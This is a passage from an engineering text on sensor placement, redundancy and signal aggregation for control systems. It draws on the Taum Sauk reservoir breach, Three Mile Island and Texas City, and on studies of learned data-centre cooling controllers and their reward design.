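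One warning came on 25 September, when workers saw water spilling over the wall in the wind and rain left over from Hurricane Rita. Another came two days later, when the plant superintendent found calm water within four inches of the top while the display read 1,596 feet. One of the three sensors differed from the other two by about a foot, so the staff removed it from the calculation, and the display then showed the mean of the remaining two. They also added 0.4 feet to the displayed level to bring it closer to what they could see.

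They may not have understood which way the rejected sensor was wrong. The superintendent wrote in his email that it was reading high. But removing a high reading should have lowered the mean, and he reported that the displayed level rose to about 1,596.2 feet. His numbers fit better if the sensor was reading low.

By then the level calculation in the computer was

level = ((TX2 − 9.38) + (TX3 − 2.4)) / 2 + 0.4

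where TX2 and TX3 are the levels from the two remaining sensors. Laboratory tests after the breach found that TX2 read 7.86 feet too high and TX3 0.85 feet too high. The program was therefore subtracting about 1.5 feet more from each than its calibration error required. The extra may have corrected for the height at which the sensors actually hung, which would explain why it was nearly the same for both. Hendron and colleagues found no stated basis for the numbers. An engineer checking the program in October could not have known whether they were still right.

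In early October the staff saw that the pipe had bent and understood that this made the display read low. On 7 October they lowered the last pump's automatic stop from 1,596 to 1,594 feet, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", as one email put it. This gave them a fixed two-foot allowance for an error that could still grow. They also planned a repair, and by 23 November they had the materials but were having trouble finding a date for the diver.

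The gap between the displayed and actual water levels grew again during the last fill. Soon after the second pump started, at 23:13 on 13 December, the displayed level stayed flat for about 12 minutes. Two pumps should have raised the water by about two feet in that time. The panel attributed the flat reading to the sensors rising as fast as the water.

### The backup probes

If the pressure sensors failed, two conductivity probes were supposed to stop the pumps. These are metal rods that complete an electrical circuit when water touches them. In November 2004 the installers placed them at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and either one could stop the pumps.

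By February 2005 a contractor had changed the program so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds. He later said he did this to match a similar change to the low-level probes. Somebody also raised both probes, and the investigators never learned who or why. After the breach the probes were at about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet, 7 and 4 inches below the top of the wall beside them. The embankment had settled unevenly since 1963, and 33 of the wall's panels were lower than the upper probe, so water would spill over those panels before it could reach that probe. The probes and their relays worked perfectly in later tests.

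The 60-second delay did little harm, because one pump took 15 minutes to raise a nearly full reservoir by a foot, or less than an inch a minute. The panel estimates that the water reached 1,597.0 feet at about 05:07. At that rate, it had passed 1,596.2 feet about 12 minutes earlier. If the probes had still been at their original heights, even the new rule would have stopped the last pump by about 04:56, with most of a foot to spare.

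### What another gauge would have shown

Taum Sauk had another instrument that could have exposed the error. A gauge in the powerhouse measured the pressure in the penstock, the pipe that carries water between the reservoir and the machines. When the water is still, that pressure depends on the height of the water above the gauge, so it gives the reservoir level. The gauge was about a mile and a half from the reservoir's instrument box, and nothing that happened to the plastic pipe could affect it. In the first three months of 2005, the two measurements agreed closely.

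At 05:50 on 13 December, just after a fill, the reservoir sensors gave 1,591.7 feet and the penstock gauge gave 1,595.9. An hour and a half later, after the plant had drawn the water down by ten feet, the difference was still 4.2 feet. Adding it to the automatic stop shows how serious this was:

1,594.0 + 4.2 = 1,598.2 ft

The stop was set more than a foot above the lowest part of the wall. Comparing the two readings would have given about 23 hours' warning. The same correction to the last reading before the breach gives 1,597.9 feet, but the panel thinks the water probably rose no higher than 1,597.7 feet because the upper probe never tripped.

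The time of the comparison mattered too. Siemens compared the two measurements at times when the plant was neither pumping nor generating:

| Time, December 2005 | Reservoir sensors minus penstock gauge |
|---|---|
| 1 December, 16:00 | +0.7 ft |
| 2 December, 11:00 | −2.2 ft |
| 3 December, 08:00 | −1.0 ft |
| 12 December, 16:00 | −1.4 ft |
| 13 December, 08:00 | −4.3 ft |
| 13 December, 22:00 | −1.1 ft |

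The pipe seems to have been pushed out of line during pumping and to have drifted back during generation. An engineer who made the comparison at 22:00 on 13 December, half an hour before the last fill began, would have found an error of only 1.1 feet. Correcting the final reading by that amount gives 1,594.8 feet, which looks safe. A useful check would have compared the two levels after every fill and kept its alarm on until someone found the cause, even if the readings later agreed again. With a threshold of two feet, the alarm would have sounded on 2 December.

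The comparison is also limited when water is moving, because the pressure in the penstock then depends on friction and flow speed as well. The steel-lined part of the tunnel is 18.5 feet across, according to Paul C. Rizzo Associates. With one pump delivering its maximum of 3,000 cubic feet a second, flow speed alone accounts for about 2 feet of water pressure there, and with two pumps, nearly 8 feet. These effects are as large as the error the check was meant to find. The panel says the gauge would need a correction during pumping, and nobody had worked one out.

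While the pumps are running, a designer can use a cruder check, because the computer has data on which pumps are on and roughly how fast each should raise the level. If the displayed level stays flat for 12 minutes with two pumps running, then either the display is wrong, water is escaping, or the pumps aren't delivering, and any of these is a reason to stop.

### Direct and proxy readings

What mattered at Taum Sauk was the freeboard, the distance from the water to the lowest point of the wall. Nothing measured it. The pressure readings were proxy readings, measurements of something related from which the controller inferred what it needed:

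freeboard = C − (z + d)

Here C is the height of the lowest point of the wall, z is the height of the sensors, and d is the depth of water above them. The sensors measured only d. The value of z came from the installation, and C came from a survey of a wall that had sunk by as much as two feet. A three-foot error in either would make the freeboard wrong by three feet, however accurate the sensors were.

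Proxy readings are often unavoidable, and a pressure sensor does have the advantage of following the level through the whole range of the reservoir. The designer then has to keep the limit far enough from danger to cover the errors:

highest safe stop = lowest wall − largest error in the reading − waves − rise before the pump stops

With the largest error in the table (4.3 feet), 0.15 feet for waves and 0.07 feet for a minute's pumping, this gives 1,597.0 − 4.3 − 0.15 − 0.07, or about 1,592.5 feet. The actual setting was 1,594 feet. Even 1,592.5 would be optimistic, because the largest possible error may be greater than any recorded. Hendron and colleagues criticise the original margin of one foot because the people making key decisions about the installation didn't know the height of the lowest wall to within a foot.

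A direct reading would avoid most of this arithmetic. A probe fixed to the lowest panel, a foot below its top, would show when the freeboard had shrunk to a foot, even if the panel had sunk, because the probe would sink with it. It would not measure the level the rest of the time, so the pressure sensors would still be needed. In October 2005 the owner planned to add a probe just below the old stop level, partly so that staff could check the pressure readings against it.

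A reading can also be a proxy for the position of a machine. In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. According to the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the human operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The lamp correctly showed the command to close, but it did not measure the valve's position. A switch on the valve stem or a flow meter in the pipe beyond it would have shown that the valve was still open. Software has the same weakness when a program reports "pump stopped" because it sent the stop command.

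### Measuring range

A sensor also has to work in the dangerous state. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, operators were filling a 170-foot distillation tower during a start-up. The level transmitter covered a five-foot span near the bottom. The liquid rose far above this span and overflowed from the top, while the display showed a level of less than ten feet and falling (US Chemical Safety Board, 2007). The vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people.

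The instrument measured the level by the upward push of the liquid on a submerged cylinder. Once liquid covered the cylinder completely, the push depended only on the liquid's density, however much further the level rose. The liquid was warming and becoming less dense, so the reading fell. Any controller relying on that reading would have concluded that the tower was slowly draining.

The designer should ask what each sensor will read in each critical state, including states that should never occur. A reading at the top of a sensor's range means the true value is at least that high, and the controller has to treat it that way. The backup probes at Taum Sauk also had a range problem, because the water could hardly get high enough to reach the upper one.

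A sensor with a wider range is less precise, because makers usually state accuracy as a percentage of full range. The penstock gauge covered about 900 feet and the reservoir sensors about 235, so at the same percentage the gauge's error would be almost four times as large. If the percentage were 0.1%, for example, the errors would be 0.9 feet and 0.24 feet. The gauge would then be too coarse for holding a level to within a few inches but good enough to reveal a four-foot mistake. A plant can use a precise, narrow-range instrument for routine control and a coarse, wide-range one to check it.

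### Several sensors, one cause

Designers add sensors so that one can fail without harm, and then they have to decide how to combine the readings. Suppose three sensors measure the same level and give 1,596.0, 1,596.1 and 1,589.0 feet. The mean is 1,593.7, so one bad sensor has pulled the result down by more than two feet. The median, the middle value, is 1,596.0 and ignores the bad sensor. A vote, in which each sensor reports whether the level is above the limit and the majority decides, ignores it too. (Averaging is also a way to compress readings from different places, which carries other risks.)

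With only two sensors, the median is the same as the mean, and the controller can detect that the sensors disagree but not which is wrong. Taum Sauk was in this position after September 2005. In the laboratory, its sensor TX2 read about 7.1 feet higher at 5 °C than at 20 °C. The same shift in the reservoir in December would have raised the mean of two sensors by 3.6 feet, compared with 2.4 feet for a mean of three, and stopped the pumps earlier. The owner doubted that the shift happened outside the test, but the example shows how two errors can partly cancel in a mean and go unnoticed.

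None of these methods helps when one cause moves every sensor together. All three pressure sensors hung side by side in the same pipe, so when it bent, the mean, median, majority and even the highest reading all fell. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes several supposedly separate sensors wrong at once. Siemens plotted the three readings for 11 December and found that they moved in parallel. Sensors that share a support will give matching readings whether the level they show is true or false, but an operator might have taken the match as confirmation.

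Even if few sensor failures have a shared cause, those few can account for most of the cases in which two sensors both miss an overfill. Suppose each sensor misses a real overfill once in 100 times. If the two fail independently, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses come from something that disables both, such as a bent pipe, both will miss it about 11 times in 10,000, and 10 of those 11 will be due to the shared cause. Adding a third sensor in the same pipe would prevent only about one of the 11.

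Shared causes of failure therefore matter more than the number of sensors. The reviewer can list each sensor's mounting, power supply, cable, program, calibration reference and maintenance crew, and look for entries that recur. Using a different physical principle helps only if it removes a shared cause. The penstock gauge measured pressure, as the reservoir sensors did, but it was the better check because it was in a different place. The conductivity probes used a different principle, and the panel calls them a good second line of defence in concept, but they failed because whoever set them measured from the nearest piece of wall instead of the lowest.

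The probes also depended on the same network of computers as everything else. A programming error on 16 September 2005 disconnected the second pumping unit from all the probes, and nobody noticed until after the breach. The error made no difference on the night of the breach because the computer had already stopped that unit normally. Siemens notes that the plant had no hardwired interlock that could cut off the pumps without going through those computers.

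### Either sensor, or both

When a machine has two sensors that can trigger a stop, the designer has to choose whether it stops when either one trips or only when both do. Requiring both reduces false stops but makes the machine more likely to keep running when it should stop. According to an email, the staff at Taum Sauk had chosen the height of the probes so that ordinary waves wouldn't cause nuisance trips.

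Let m be the chance that a sensor misses a real overfill and f the chance that it trips falsely during a fill. The table shows the costs for invented figures of m = 0.01, f = 0.001, 300 fills a year and $5,000 for each false stop. The main control fails once in 20 years, which costs $100 million if the backup also misses the overfill. In the last column, a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects every sensor.

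| Rule for stopping | Chance of a missed overfill | Chance of a false stop per fill | Yearly cost, independent sensors | Yearly cost, some shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.001 | $51,500 | $51,500 |
| Either of two | m² = 0.0001 | about 2f = 0.002 | $3,500 | $8,400 |
| Both of two | about 2m = 0.02 | f² = 0.000001 | $99,500 | $94,600 |
| Any two of three | about 3m² = 0.0003 | about 3f² = 0.000003 | $1,500 | $6,200 |

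Requiring both sensors to detect the danger before stopping the pump costs almost twice as much here as having only one sensor, because the protection fails if either sensor fails. Requiring both would be cheaper if false stops were very costly, as they can be when an emergency stop damages the machine, but stopping a pump for the night costs little. Designers often pay for a third sensor and require any two of the three to detect the danger, because this limits both missed dangers and false stops.

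One gentler way to deal with waves is to add a delay, which removes brief false signals and, as at Taum Sauk, may barely reduce safety. Another is to follow what the panel describes as normal practice, in which the first sensor raises an alarm and the second stops the machine if the condition keeps getting worse. Taum Sauk's lower probe had no alarm. Estimates of the highest water level range from about 1,597.4 to 1,597.7 feet, so the water may well have reached that probe without alerting anyone.

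### Where to put sensors for a learned controller

A learned policy adds another difficulty because it adapts to where its sensors were during training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls* (Akhare, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much sensor position matters in two simulated flows. Its policies learned offline, from stored records, without experimenting on the plant.

The first simulation used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a one-dimensional equation with chaotic solutions that researchers use as a simple stand-in for turbulence. Four actuators pushed on the flow to calm it, and eight sensors each measured it at one point. The researchers used records of 10,000 runs under a medium-quality controller to train a separate policy for each of four sensor layouts, then tested each policy on 200 starting conditions. Three of the policies beat the controller that had produced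 the records. The fourth, whose sensors were furthest from the actuators, did worse than the other three. The researchers think this is because those sensors picked up less of the motion that the actuators could influence.

They then moved the sensors slightly without retraining the policies. The shifts were random, with a standard deviation of 1/48 (about 2%) of the length of the flow. Performance dropped sharply over ten shifted layouts for each policy, with 20 runs on each layout. When they instead varied the sensor positions during training and gave the network the current positions as an input, the policies were much more robust to the same shifts.

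The researchers also let the training process move the sensors to wherever the policy's expected reward was highest. From all four starting layouts, the sensors moved towards a similar pattern. Performance improved for two of the layouts, including the bad one, and stayed about the same for the other two, which were already good.

Sensor position mattered less in the second simulation, which modeled air flowing over a wing. The controller used three jets on the upper surface to steady the lift, and six sensors measured speed and pressure. The researchers trained policies on 2,000 recorded runs and tested three sensor layouts, again with 200 runs each. With all three layouts, the policies performed about as well as the controller that had produced the recordings. Moving the sensors slightly after training still hurt the performance of policies trained with fixed sensors.

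These results come from simulations in which the policy acted only on current readings. A policy with memory might compensate for a poor layout. The reward also measured average performance, so a layout that scores well could still miss a rare fault, and a designer would have to check the chosen layout separately against the list of critical states. The robust policies also depended on being given the sensors' positions. If a sensor moves unnoticed, as those at Taum Sauk did, the network receives its old position along with a reading from the new one. A designer can test for this in simulation by moving each sensor as far as its mounting might allow, leaving the position input unchanged, and checking whether the policy still acts safely.

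## Combine many signals without hiding the one that matters

Taum Sauk's computer averaged readings from two sensors that measured the same water level. Large plants more often average readings from different places, such as the temperatures of ten cooling branches. A gauge that disagrees with two others on the same tank is probably faulty, but a branch that is much hotter than the other nine may be the emergency the controller has to catch, and averaging can hide it.

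There are still good reasons to combine readings. Averaging reduces noise. If 100 thermometers have independent random errors of 1 °C, their mean has an error of 0.1 °C. Averaging also saves storage. Ten thousand sensors read once a second produce 864 million readings a day, but their ten-minute means come to 1.44 million. It also gives a learning program fewer inputs. Using a simulated data centre, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025, *LC-Opt*) found that a single learner in charge of the whole cooling system learned poorly, partly because it had so much to observe.

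The price is extra aliasing, because states that the instruments separated clearly can have the same summary.

### Ten branches with the same mean

Suppose liquid flows through ten parallel branches, each cooling its own group of servers, and all ten groups are at 45 °C. Then one branch clogs. Its servers heat to 90 °C, while the coolant it no longer takes goes to the other nine branches and cools their servers to 40 °C. The mean temperature is still 45 °C. The last column of the table adds a different fault, a broken sensor that reads zero while the other nine groups are at 50 °C.

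| Figure | All ten at 45 °C | Nine at 40 °C, one at 90 °C | Nine at 50 °C, one reading 0 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Median | 45 | 40 | 50 |
| Maximum | 45 | 90 | 50 |
| Minimum | 45 | 40 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Number over 60 °C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The maximum, the standard deviation and the count all distinguish the clogged branch from the healthy plant. The median, which was useful for rejecting a bad gauge, falls by 5 °C and makes the plant look cooler. The standard deviation doesn't distinguish a clogged branch from a broken sensor, so a controller that receives only the mean and standard deviation, as is common, will confuse the two.

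The controller can't locate the fault from these figures, because swapping any two branches leaves all six unchanged. The maximum is enough if the right response is to stop the whole installation, but if it is to move work off the hot servers, the controller also needs the number that identifies the hottest branch.

The effect of a mean depends on how many units share the change. A rise of d in one unit out of n raises the mean by d/n, while random errors of size σ in each reading leave an error of σ/√n in the mean. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

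one unit changes: d/(σ√n)  every unit changes: d√n/σ

If a reading shifts by d and its noise has standard deviation σ, the signal-to-noise ratio is d/σ. Averaging readings from n units with independent noise multiplies that ratio by √n when the whole plant shifts by d, but divides it by √n when only one unit does. With 10,000 branches, a 45 °C rise in one moves the mean by 0.0045 °C.

Using the maximum avoids this dilution but brings other problems. One sensor that fails high sets the figure for the whole plant. Noise also pushes the maximum up. With random errors of 1 °C, the highest of ten equally warm branches will read about 1.5 °C too high on average, and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9 °C too high, so an alarm limit that worked on a small test rig may give constant false alarms in the full installation. The maximum can also miss a fault. If a lightly loaded branch normally runs at 30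 °C and climbs to 44 °C, the maximum doesn't change as long as the busiest branch is at 45 °C. A designer can catch this by subtracting each branch's expected temperature at its present load from its reading, then taking the maximum of the differences, which here would be 14 °C.

A count doesn't show how far each unit is over the limit. The fixed-rule controller that Naug and colleagues used for comparison uses weights to account for this. A cabinet of servers above a critical temperature for two minutes adds three "requests" for cooling, one above a warning temperature adds two, and a busy cabinet that is warming up adds one. If the total is two or more, the rule lowers the coolant supply temperature by 0.3 °C for each request. A total of three could come from one critical cabinet or from three busy ones, and the rule lowers the temperature by 0.9 °C in either case. If the critical cabinet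 has a blocked pipe, slightly cooler coolant for every cabinet may do little to cool it.

One critical cabinet adds three requests to this total whether the hall has 5 cabinets or 25, so other cabinets don't dilute its signal. But 25 busy cabinets that are all warming slightly would add up to a requested drop of 7.5 °C, more than eight times the response to the critical one (although the rule never sets the supply temperature below 18 °C).

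### Changes that cancel

A sum can stay constant while its parts change a lot in opposite directions. Grid operators often work with demand net of rooftop solar, because the panels reduce what the grid has to deliver. In an invented example, customers use 10,000 MW on a mild day and their panels supply 3,000 MW, so net demand is 7,000 MW. On a hot, bright day, they use 12,000 MW and the panels supply 5,000 MW, so net demand is still 7,000 MW.

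If thick cloud then cuts solar output by 80%, net demand rises by 2,400 MW on the mild day and by 4,000 MW on the hot one. A controller that holds 3,000 MW in reserve can cover the first rise but falls 1,000 MW short on the second. The controller needs a separate estimate of solar output to choose the right reserve, and the operator can make that estimate from measured sunlight and the installed capacity of the panels.

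In cooling plants, a total can also hide how the load is distributed. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) analyses a year of ten-minute records from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Three coolant loops carry away its heat, and one of them carries most of it. Waste heat averaged about 9 MW, but the total would be the same if each loop carried 3 MW or if one carried 7 MW and the others 1 MW each.

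Jadhav and Liu kept the readings for each loop and added an imbalance index, which captures how much of the heat the dominant loop carries. If that index were the loop's share, it would be 0.33 in the even case and 0.78 in the uneven one. It would stay the same if the dominant load moved to a different loop, so it can't replace the loop readings. When they looked for possible savings, they required each proposed change to preserve the total heat removal to within a set fraction and to keep at least 90% of the flow in every loop. With only the limit on the total, one loop could have lost its flow while the others made up the difference.

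### Peaks that vanish over time

Averaging over time dilutes a short event just as averaging over units dilutes a local one. If a temperature jumps by 30 °C for two minutes, the fifteen-minute mean rises by only 4 °C.

The same thing can happen in the score researchers use to judge a controller. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCoPilot*, describe a system in which a language model writes the reward function and a neural network then generates the controller for a data centre's cooling. In simulation, they measured how well it kept to temperature limits by averaging the number of degrees outside the permitted band over the day's 96 fifteen-minute steps. If the room is 10 °C too hot for one step and within the band for the other 95, the score is 10/96, or about 0.10 °C. A room that stays 0.1 °C too hot all day gets practically the same score, although the 10 °C spike might shut servers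 down and the 0.1 °C excess would hardly matter.

DCoPilot's average violations were below 0.2 °C in all five groups of tasks, against several degrees for some of the alternatives. That is a good result for typical behaviour, but a low average doesn't rule out a short, large excursion. Detecting one would take a separate figure, such as the highest temperature of the day or the longest unbroken time above the limit. The averaging window for a control signal should also be much shorter than the time the equipment can survive a fault.

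### One figure, two causes

Some aggregates fail because the same value can have opposite explanations. Suppose a cloud service completes 200 requests a second. It may be receiving only 200, with most of its servers idle, or it may be receiving 2,000, with its servers so overloaded that most requests time out. A controller that removes servers when throughput is low will correctly remove idle servers in the first case but make the overload much worse in the second.

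The number of requests in progress distinguishes the two. By Little's law, the average time a request spends in a steady system equals the number in progress divided by the throughput. At 200 requests per second, the average time is 0.05 seconds with 10 requests in progress and 100 seconds with 20,000.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a well-known ratio in data centres, has the same weakness. It is the total power of the facility divided by the power of its computers, so a lower figure suggests less overhead. Frontier's is close to 1.05 for most of the year. Jadhav and Liu found that it rises when the computers have little to do, because pumps and fans draw some power regardless. A PUE of 1.07 could come from 8 MW of computing and 0.56 MW of overhead, which may be normal for a quiet night, or from 15 MW of computing and 1.05 MW of overhead, when 0.75 MW would have been enough to give the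 usual 1.05. Only the second case is a reason to look for waste. The simplest fix is to give the controller both power readings instead of their ratio.

A more ambitious fix is to compare each reading with the value expected under current conditions. Jadhav and Liu trained a model to predict overhead power from the computing load, flows and temperatures, and counted any power above the prediction as excess. The excess came to about 85 MWh for the year.

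But that total is also an aggregate, and it can include both real waste and prediction error. Jadhav and Liu set every negative difference to zero before adding up, so prediction errors could no longer cancel out. Their model's average error on test data was 0.026 MW. If errors in both directions were equally large, the positive ones would average 0.013 MW over all the records. Over roughly 8,300 hours of data, that adds up to 108 MWh even with no waste. Much of the 85 MWh may therefore be prediction error. The excess was concentrated in particular months and hours, which is some evidence of real waste, although a model's errors can cluster in the same way. A fair check would be to calculate the same sum for a period when engineers know the plant was running well.

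### A total that moves against every part

In Simpson's paradox, a total changes in one direction while every subgroup changes in the other, because the mix of subgroups has changed as well. Imagine a controller that releases new software to more servers whenever the overall failure rate falls. The service handles light and heavy requests, and heavy ones fail more often. With invented figures:

| Requests | Old release | New release |
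|---|---|---|
| Light | 50 of 5,000 fail (1.0%) | 135 of 9,000 fail (1.5%) |
| Heavy | 500 of 5,000 fail (10%) | 150 of 1,000 fail (15%) |
| All | 550 of 10,000 fail (5.5%) | 285 of 10,000 fail (2.9%) |

The new release is 50% worse for both kinds of request, but the controller would roll it out everywhere because the release happened to receive mostly light requests.

The overall failure rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the traffic. To compare the releases fairly, the designer can hold those shares fixed. With the old half-and-half mix, the new release would fail on 0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 15%, or 8.25%, of requests, compared with 5.5% for the old one.

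Correcting for the mix of requests works only if the mix changed for reasons unrelated to the release. If heavy requests became so slow that users gave up on them, the drop in heavy traffic is itself a symptom, and the correction would hide it. The controller should therefore receive each group's share of traffic along with its failure rate. Choosing the groups also requires knowing what determines which requests go where, since a finer split might reverse the comparison again.

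### What LC-Opt's agents can see

LC-Opt, a current design, keeps local detail down to the blade group, a set of servers on one branch of the coolant. It starts from a digital twin of Frontier's cooling system, which is a detailed simulation matched to the real plant. Naug and colleagues added valves that divide the coolant in each cabinet among its blade groups. The learning agents receive the average temperature and the power of every blade group, and they set the coolant temperature, the pump flow and the valves.

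The researchers split the observations so that one shared policy handles each cabinet's readings separately, which kept the learning problem manageable without averaging across cabinets. In a simulation with 5 cabinets of 3 blade groups, the fixed rules kept the blade groups between 20 and 40 °C for 76.9% of the time, and independent agents did so for 78.2%. Splitting the observations and centralising the choice of actions raised this to 90.5%. Also giving the policy separate outputs for the valves and for the other settings raised it to 95.6%. When a plant has many similar units, splitting the observations is often a better way to reduce the inputs than taking a mean, because it preserves each unit's readings.

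Detail is most useful when the controller can act on it. When the learned policy set only each cabinet's coolant temperature and flow, and the fixed rules still ran the cooling towers, temperatures stayed in range 64.9% of the time. Giving the policy control of the valves raised that to 77.1%.

With readings for each blade group, the researchers could also see a weakness in their best policy that an average over the cabinet could have hidden. The policy gave little coolant to Blade Group 1, which used less power than the others, and that group sometimes ran slightly warm. The researchers list this as something to fix.

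The readings can't show temperature differences between servers in the same blade group. If a group contained ten servers, one at 90 °C and nine at 40 °C would look the same to the agent as ten at 45 °C. Naug and colleagues do not report such a failure, and their simulation could not have produced one, because it represents each blade group by a single temperature. For the same reason, adding a sensor for every server would appear to bring no benefit when tested in the simulation. To test that change, a designer first needs a model in which servers in the same group can have different temperatures. The researchers list modelling individual chips as future work.

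The headline score could also hide a group that was often out of range. If 95.6% is an average over the 15 blade groups, as its label suggests, the groups were out of range 4.4% of the time on average. That could mean 4.4% for every group, or about 66% for one group and none for the other fourteen. The temperatures the paper plots for Blade Group 1 look far better than 66% out of range, but a reader can't rule out that case from the average alone. Reporting the worst group's figure beside the mean would show whether it occurred.

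### From one room temperature to every rack

Air-cooled data centres have often used a much coarser description, with one temperature for a whole room. *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) starts from this assumption. Its controller, Safari, checks each action a learned policy proposes against a model of the room. If the model predicts that the room will get too hot, Safari makes the smallest change to the action that prevents this. In simulation, Safari used 18% to 26.6% less power than conventional control and had 94.5% to 99% fewer temperature violations than a learner that relied on penalties.

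Those violations concern a room in which the air is perfectly mixed. Real rooms contain different equipment with different workloads, so one rack can overheat while the average is comfortable. Wang and colleagues therefore extended Safari to predict temperatures across the room. A full simulation of the airflow would take too long to run before every action. They ran it in advance and extracted a small set of temperature patterns, so that

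temperature at a point ≈ c₁ × pattern 1 at that point + c₂ × pattern 2 at that point + …

The model then has to predict only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. This is also a kind of aggregation, but unlike a mean, it keeps the location of a hot spot. However, it can describe only combinations of patterns that appeared in the advance simulations. If nobody simulated a blocked air vent, the hot spot it causes may match none of them.

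With this extension, Safari used 14% less power than a standard feedback controller while staying within its temperature limits. The two sets of experiments used different comparisons, so the lower saving doesn't show how much monitoring the whole room reduces the savings.

Members of the same team then included individual racks in their safety measure in *Toward Model-Assisted Safe Reinforcement Learning for Data Center Cooling Control* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023). This work replaced the assumption of a uniform temperature with a measure of rack-level compliance, according to a review by Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*.

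Measures of this kind can dilute a fault too. Ullah and colleagues mention the rack cooling index as one example of a safety constraint. In its usual form, it adds up the degrees by which racks exceed a recommended temperature and compares the sum with the most that all the racks together could exceed it while staying within their allowable limit:

index = 100% × (1 − total excess / (number of racks × (allowable − recommended)))

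For example, a data center might have 100 racks with a recommended maximum temperature of 27 °C and an allowable maximum of 32 °C. If one rack is at 40 °C and the rest are at or below 27 °C, the total excess over the recommended maximum is 13 °C out of an allowable 500 °C, and the index is 97.4%. The index would be the same if thirteen racks were at a harmless 28 °C and the rest were at or below 27 °C. A controller that uses such an index also needs the temperature of the hottest rack.

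A learned model can also represent each piece of equipment separately. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, with 14% to 21% savings in cooling energy and no breach of the safety limits. Li and colleagues note that this method models how the equipment interacts with a graph neural network, which represents the parts of a system and the links between them. Live tests like this are still rare. Of 28 studies of data-centre control that Ullah and colleagues classified from their abstracts, 18 used only simulation or recorded data, and 5 used physical hardware or a production facility.

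### When the reward uses the same figure

A learning agent can receive every branch temperature and still ignore an overheating branch if its reward is an aggregate. Suppose the reward is minus the sum of the ten branch temperatures. It is −450 both when all ten are at 45 °C and when nine are at 40 °C and one is at 90 °C, so the agent has no reason to prefer the healthy plant. If it can cool the nine to 39 °C, the reward rises to −441. The agent will then learn to let one branch overheat to cool the others, and more sensors or training won't change that.

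LC-Opt uses a reward of this form, the negative of the combined temperature of the blade groups. Naug and colleagues don't report a case this extreme. In their simulation, a starved group may heat up faster than the others cool down, so starving it would lower the reward. That protection depends on the physics of the plant and the range of faults in training, so a designer should check it before relying on it.

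A safer reward penalises each branch for its own excess temperature, for example by summing max(0, Tᵢ − 60) over all branches. That penalty is 0 for the healthy plant and 30 for the clogged one, and cooling the other nine branches can't reduce it. Dividing by the number of branches would dilute the penalty again. Penalising only the hottest branch also works in principle, but then a second overheating branch adds nothing until it becomes the hottest.

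Both the reward and the observation have to distinguish the fault from normal operation. Correcting only the reward and leaving the observation as a mean penalizes the agent for overheated branches that it can't detect.

The measure used to select or approve a controller needs the same attention. DCoPilot ranks the reward functions its language model generates partly by how much the resulting controllers violate the limits. A ranking based on an average that shrinks short peaks can favour reward functions that allow them, and a final test using the same average will then confirm the choice.

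### Choose a small set and test it

The table of critical pairs gives the designer something to test summaries against. A workable procedure is:

1. For each pair, write down which units differ, by how much and for how long. Use the load at which the difference is smallest.
2. Compute every candidate summary in both states. Count the pair as separated only if the difference exceeds normal variation and sensor error by a margin chosen in advance.
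3. Pick the summary that separates the most costly pairs, then the one that separates most of the rest, and continue until none remain. If no summary separates a pair, divide the units into smaller groups or pass on the individual readings.
4. Wherever the right action applies to one unit, add that unit's identity.
5. Remove each summary in turn. If every pair is still separate without it, leave it out.
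6. Repeat the check for the reward and for the scores that decide whether the controller goes into service.

For the ten branches, take the three states in the first table and add a fourth in which all ten are at 65 °C. Each state calls for a different action: carry on, move work off the clogged branch, replace the sensor, or cool the whole plant harder. Suppose the margin is 10 °C. The maximum is 45, 90, 50 and 65 °C in the four states, so it separates every pair except the healthy plant and the broken sensor, which differ by only 5 °C. The minimum is 45, 40, 0 and 65 °C, so it separates that pair by 45 °C. Four figures are therefore enough instead of ten: the maximum, the minimum, and the numbers of the two branches they come from. The mean and standard deviation would not be enough, because they are the same for the clogged branch and the broken sensor.

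Invented states are tidier than real ones, so the designer should repeat the test on recorded data. A program can take records from a healthy period, add a realistic fault to one unit at a time, and recompute the summaries and the reward. The test should cover the smallest, coolest and busiest units, in both quiet and busy periods. Suppose a 15 °C rise changes the maximum temperature when added to any of nine branches, but not when added to the tenth, which normally runs at 30 °C. The tenth branch is still cooler than the hottest one, so the maximum doesn't show its fault. The designer can switch to deviations from each branch's expected temperature and retest.

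## Use history, and mark readings that are old, missing or invalid

A cooling branch at 55 °C may be heating up towards a failure or cooling down after one. A reading from five minutes ago can show which, whereas no summary of the current temperatures can. Keeping earlier readings is usually cheaper than buying a sensor, but it helps only if the controller can distinguish current, old and missing readings.

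### Four kinds of memory

The simplest memory is a stack, in which the controller receives the last few readings along with the newest one. Two successive water levels, for example, show how fast a reservoir is rising. A stack leaves out anything that happened before its window, so a controller that keeps an hour of readings has no record of a valve that jammed two hours ago. A longer window adds inputs, and 50 measurements over twelve steps already make 600. *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports steadier temperatures after adding a memory of past observations to learned controllers in simulated buildings. The controllers cut temperature violations by up to 28.5% and power by up to 12.1% against a baseline, but those figures also reflect the choice of algorithm and training data.

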